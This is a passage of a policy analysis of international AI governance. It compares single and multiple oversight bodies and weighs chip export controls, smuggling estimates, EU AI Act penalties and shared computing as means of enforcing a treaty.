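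Nuclear history supports dividing the work among several bodies more than the phrase "IAEA for AI" suggests. The IAEA inspects civilian material, but a separate group of exporting countries coordinates controls on nuclear sales, and the United States and Russia checked each other's missiles under their own treaties. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, divides the work similarly. National regulators would supervise developers, an international agency would monitor and harmonise their rules, and a separate agreement would control the spread of advanced chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes that a network of national AI safety institutes do the auditing, and these institutes could pause development above a compute threshold.

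Several bodies are also more likely than one to discover a concealed incident, but only if they have separate sources of information. If five bodies each had an independent 30% chance of discovering it, the chance that at least one did would be about 83%. If all five relied on the same company's report, the chance would be no higher than with one body. Existing AI bodies are closer to the second case because most depend on what companies choose to disclose.

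The case for several bodies is therefore strongest for research, standards and testing, where experiments are useful and a failure in one place does little harm. It is weaker for inspections, because an operator could play competing inspectorates off against one another and each additional inspectorate could leak secrets.

### Who would control a strong agency

An agency able to stop dangerous AI could also stop a competitor or a political opponent. The proposed superintelligence ban would let the head of its technical body immediately tighten compute limits and widen research restrictions in an emergency. Two governments would control that official and could use those powers to preserve their lead over everyone else. A government could also use its lists of AI researchers to watch critics at home.

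Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty carries a risk of authoritarian abuse, but argue that the alternative is worse because between one and ten people, with almost no public oversight, might control the first superintelligence. Whether people accept this case for a powerful agency depends largely on how soon they expect superintelligence. Those who consider it remote or impossible would see the treaty as creating a real danger to prevent one that is unlikely or does not exist.

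Companies could capture a weaker body. Infobae reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are preparing a self-regulatory organisation, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which could open around the end of 2026. It is modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Meta and Nvidia oppose it because they say it would protect the three largest laboratories from smaller competitors. Both have commercial interests, but the concern is reasonable. Requiring every developer to pay for a $20 million audit would barely affect a company with $20 billion in revenue, but might force a start-up with $30 million to close.

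The removal of the OPCW's first Director-General shows that a large funder can also force an agency to do what it wants. Under the superintelligence ban, the United States and China would provide the whole regular budget, so either could threaten the agency's survival by refusing to pay. The draft lets the head of the technical body make emergency changes, but they lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves them. This limit protects researchers from an overzealous official, but it also lets the United States or China end an emergency restriction by withholding consent for those 30 days.

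## Chip supply and market access as means of enforcement

Most of the proposed agencies could inspect and report, but their members would have to punish a violator themselves, by withholding something it wants. In AI, the most valuable things to withhold are chips and customers, because a developer needs chips to train a frontier model and customers to pay for it. Governments already restrict access to both for their own reasons, and their experience gives some idea of what a treaty could do.

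### Who could withhold chips

A company such as Nvidia designs an AI chip and sends the design to a manufacturer, which prints the circuits onto silicon with lithography machines that project patterns of light. Other companies make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor working. A packaging plant then joins the processor to the memory.

| Step | Leading suppliers | Home country |
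|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, with most of the market | United States |
| Lithography | ASML, the only maker of the most advanced machines | Netherlands |
| Fabrication | TSMC, which makes almost all the most advanced processors | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (over half of sales in 2025), Samsung and Micron | South Korea, South Korea and United States |

A country that lost access to these suppliers would have to replace all of them, and the step it did worst would limit its output. The United States also claims authority over some advanced chips made abroad. Chips that fall under American export rules stay under them after someone builds them into a foreign server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

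Finished chips, like their suppliers, are concentrated in a few countries and companies. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

In the simplified game about the ozone treaty, outsiders lost more by staying out as each new member joined. But a trade ban pressures an outsider to join only if it needs what the members sell. For chips, which countries join therefore matters more than how many. The Netherlands alone could do a lot to make the threat of a ban credible, while fifty countries that import all their chips would contribute only by closing smuggling routes, although that is important too.

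### What the American controls are for

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has described the restricted chips as "critical for military advantage". At a hearing on 3 December 2026 called "Protecting America's AI Advantage", senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

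The export controls on chips to China serve national advantage rather than enforce a treaty. China did not trigger them by breaking an AI agreement and cannot end them by admitting inspectors. They are still the largest test so far of whether governments can keep chips from a country that wants them.

BIS's newest rule, released on 16 November 2026, addresses a gap in the earlier ones. Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips, but they could generally rent them in other countries. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, most of the computing power available to China comes from rented chips and Chinese suppliers. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

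A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the site will provide a large amount of computing to a Chinese company. The same applies to companies from Macau and the other countries on an American list that includes Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The limit is therefore about 750 H100s, the figure in The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 330 of Nvidia's newer chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

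At the realistic speed used in the earlier examples, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore allows ordinary business use but blocks frontier training. A company cannot avoid it by splitting one run between two linked sites, because the rule counts their computing power together.

Two features of the rule would also be useful in a treaty. First, it applies to some chips after delivery, so a data centre that later starts renting them to a Chinese company needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have until mid-February 2027 to get one. Second, suppliers must check who the data centre's customers are. If the data centre refuses to tell them, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

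Shipping advanced chips to about 40 countries already required a licence, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The rule adds Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where American officials see a high risk that buyers will pass chips on to China. American companies can still ship to their own sites there if they report each month what they sent, how much and to whom. Malaysia's trade minister announced that the country's data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. An international chip registry would need much the same information, but the monthly reports go only to the American government.

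### How many chips get through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of China's, so smuggling a small share of the world's chips can do a lot to offset a ban.

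Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. The first started with indictments and news reports about chips that went missing on their way to legitimate buyers, which covered nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators had found between 10% and 80% of the smuggled chips. That assumption is the main reason for the wide range. The second method multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales. The two methods gave middle estimates of 530,000 and 700,000. Their rough agreement is reassuring, although both depend on journalists and prosecutors having noticed a fair share of the trade.

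Customs records provide separate evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Differences in how the two countries classify goods could explain part of the gap, but Epoch AI considers the pattern consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling.

Smuggled chips can cost twice the manufacturer's price, but that might not deter a government that believes AI will decide its military future. Nvidia has developed software to detect diverted chips, yet Huang (2026) conceded in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that "no company alone can stop smuggling". A treaty would have an advantage over the American rules if countries such as Malaysia and Singapore joined and had their own reasons to enforce it.

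### China's own chips

Nvidia had about 90% of China's market for AI computing before the export controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. The Chinese company Huawei is on course to have the largest share in 2026. It expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips, up from $7.5 billion a year earlier, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

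American controls are only part of the reason. In 2025, Chinese regulators banned purchases of two weaker Nvidia chips that the United States was willing to sell, apparently to help domestic suppliers, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The United States then approved sales of the more powerful H200. Nvidia disclosed in August 2026 that China had restricted those sales too, and in November the company stopped shipping the chip to China.

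Huawei is winning customers in China but not catching up with Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. David Feith, in a paper for the Hudson Institute, cites a lower estimate, with Huawei making 1–2% as much as the United States. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, and without foreign supplies, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

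Outsiders have to infer much of what happens in Chinese factories, so these forecasts could be wrong. If they are roughly right, losing foreign chips and memory would hurt China for the rest of the decade, but a treaty meant to last 30 years could not count on the loss continuing to hurt.

### Fines and access to customers

Closing a market puts pressure on a company even if it already has all the chips it needs. The EU's AI Act is the strongest existing example. The European Commission can now fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also tell the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it, and can fine a developer that refuses.

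For a company with €50 billion in turnover, a fifth of it from the EU, the largest fine would be €1.5 billion. Losing the EU market for a year would cost it up to €10 billion in sales. Withdrawal is therefore the more serious threat to a large company, provided the Commission is willing to take a popular product away from European users.

A company can also respond by staying out of the market. In 2024, Meta kept some of its new models out of the EU, complaining that the rules were unpredictable. Open-weight models are even harder to exclude. Italy's data protection authority blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, but anyone in Italy could still download and run the model. A company that uses a dangerous model only internally has no European sales of that model to lose.

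The government of the country where a developer is based can act more directly. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 18 days after a directive from the United States government. The directive rested on national authority, not a treaty. A treaty could rely on the same power only if the American government were willing to use it against an American company because an international body had found a violation.

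### A small state, a company and a great power

If a small state that cannot make AI chips bought 10,000 of them, joined the treaty and then turned the inspectors away, the other members could stop selling it more. But the chips it already had would keep working. If they failed as rarely as those at the American supercomputing centre mentioned earlier, 98% would still be running after five years.

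The state would quickly fall behind the frontier, but as training methods improved, it would still get closer to building a model of any given level of danger. At the rate of improvement described earlier, a training run that takes the state's chips 290 days now would take about 36 days in two years. A chip ban is therefore better at keeping a country from the newest models than from a model that is already dangerous. Members would be in a stronger position if they had attached conditions to the chips before selling them, or had rented out the computing power instead.

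Penalties should work best against a company in a member state, because the company needs suppliers and customers, and its own government can fine it or close it down, as the treaty would require. If the government protected the company instead, other members could close their markets to the company's products.

Even a willing government can be slow to act on suspected chip diversion. In 2024, American officials began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, but the United States did not blacklist it until 23 November 2026, according to Raj, in *Explained*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Frontier AI changes a lot in two years, so a treaty would need deadlines for acting on a finding.

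The United States would be very difficult to punish. It already has most of the world's AI computing power, and the foreign companies it relies on are in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, countries that depend on American military support. ASML's most advanced machines contain parts made in California. Europe could fine American AI companies or exclude their products, but many European businesses run on American cloud services and would suffer too.

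China already faces most of the chip restrictions that a treaty could impose as a penalty. A penalty deters violations only if a country can avoid it by complying, so the existing controls have removed much of the treaty's leverage. The United States could restore some of it by offering to relax the controls in return for inspections and reimposing them after a breach.

China can also retaliate. It dominates the supply of rare earths, metals needed for powerful magnets, and of gallium and germanium, which go into some electronics. When it cut off rare earths and magnets in 2025, the American commerce secretary said the United States resumed some Nvidia sales to get them back, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. China's commerce ministry again threatened countermeasures after the November 2026 rule, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions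 on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

Both countries can also veto UN sanctions, so an agreement between them would have to depend mostly on what each could do to the other. The agreement might last if both valued it, but a quarrel over tariffs or magnets could end it even if neither side had broken a rule about AI.

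### Credible threat or suppliers' cartel

Supporters of coercion argue that states take a promise more seriously when breaking it brings a heavy penalty. The Paris Agreement has no such penalty, and many governments have missed its deadlines. Another argument for restricting chip sales is that selling to a rival strengthens it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that China was determined to build its own chip industry "one way or another", so American chips would only help it in the meantime. In *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire also argued for keeping export controls, on the ground that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia.

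Huang believes that bans give Chinese companies a protected market and a reason to improve, whereas sales would keep China dependent on American technology. In The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs a financial research company, compared such sales to a drug dealer hooking a customer. Nvidia would benefit from selling more chips, while Anthropic would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer.

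China's refusal to buy chips that the United States had approved supports Amodei on one point, because the Chinese government evidently wanted its own chip industry whether or not Nvidia could sell there. Huang is probably right that the bans sent Huawei customers it would otherwise have had to win away from a better product. Suppliers enforcing a treaty could threaten to withhold chips only so many times before the largest buyers looked for alternatives. The threat would work longest against small countries, which cannot build their own chip industries, but they are also the least likely to train a frontier model.

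Critics also fear that such a treaty would amount to a cartel, in which the countries and companies with most of the computing power decided who else could have it and called the decision a safety measure. China's foreign ministry already calls the American controls "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). Huang gave the suspicion some support when he told senators that "America should always have access to the most advanced chips first". Trump has suggested selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Sales would then depend on how far ahead the United States is rather than on how safely China behaves.

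A treaty could answer part of this criticism by applying the same limits to the suppliers and restoring sales as soon as a violator complied. It could also copy the ozone treaty's exemption for countries that haven't joined but can prove they follow the rules. These steps would not persuade other countries if the United States kept separate controls for its own advantage, since a buyer that loses access to chips may not care much which rule caused it.

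### Computing power as a reward

Rewards can make a treaty attractive to countries that have little to fear from its penalties. The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund paid developing countries' extra costs of complying. An AI treaty could offer members computing power by helping them buy chips or giving them time on shared ones.

The $3 billion fund that Guterres has proposed could buy about 96,000 chips at the prices in the Super Micro smuggling case, where about 80,000 chips were worth $2.5 billion. That assumes the fund spent nothing on buildings, electricity or training. Divided among 100 countries, it would provide fewer than 1,000 chips each, enough for universities, hospitals and weather services to do useful work, but far too few for a country to compete with OpenAI.

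Shared data centres would suit a treaty better than gifts of chips. A member could use the centres over the internet for medical research or for models in its own languages, while inspectors monitored one large site instead of many small ones. If the member broke the rules, the operator could suspend its access the same day, without having to recover chips from a government that might refuse to return them.

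The power to suspend violators could also put countries off, because the operator could use it to punish a country for its votes at the UN. China's refusal of Nvidia's chips shows that a government may turn down a valuable product to avoid depending on a rival for it. American policy has also been hard to rely on. The United States effectively banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and lifted the ban three months later. A treaty could reduce the risk by placing shared data centres in several countries and allowing suspension only after inspectors report a breach and members vote on it.

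Shared computing would do little to attract the United States, which has plenty, or China, which would want far more than a common fund could provide. The reward most likely to interest China is legal access to American chips, which only the United States can offer. Many members of Congress instead want tighter restrictions on China. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to restrict China's access to American technology through cloud services, and another bill, introduced in April, would limit sales of chipmaking equipment to China.
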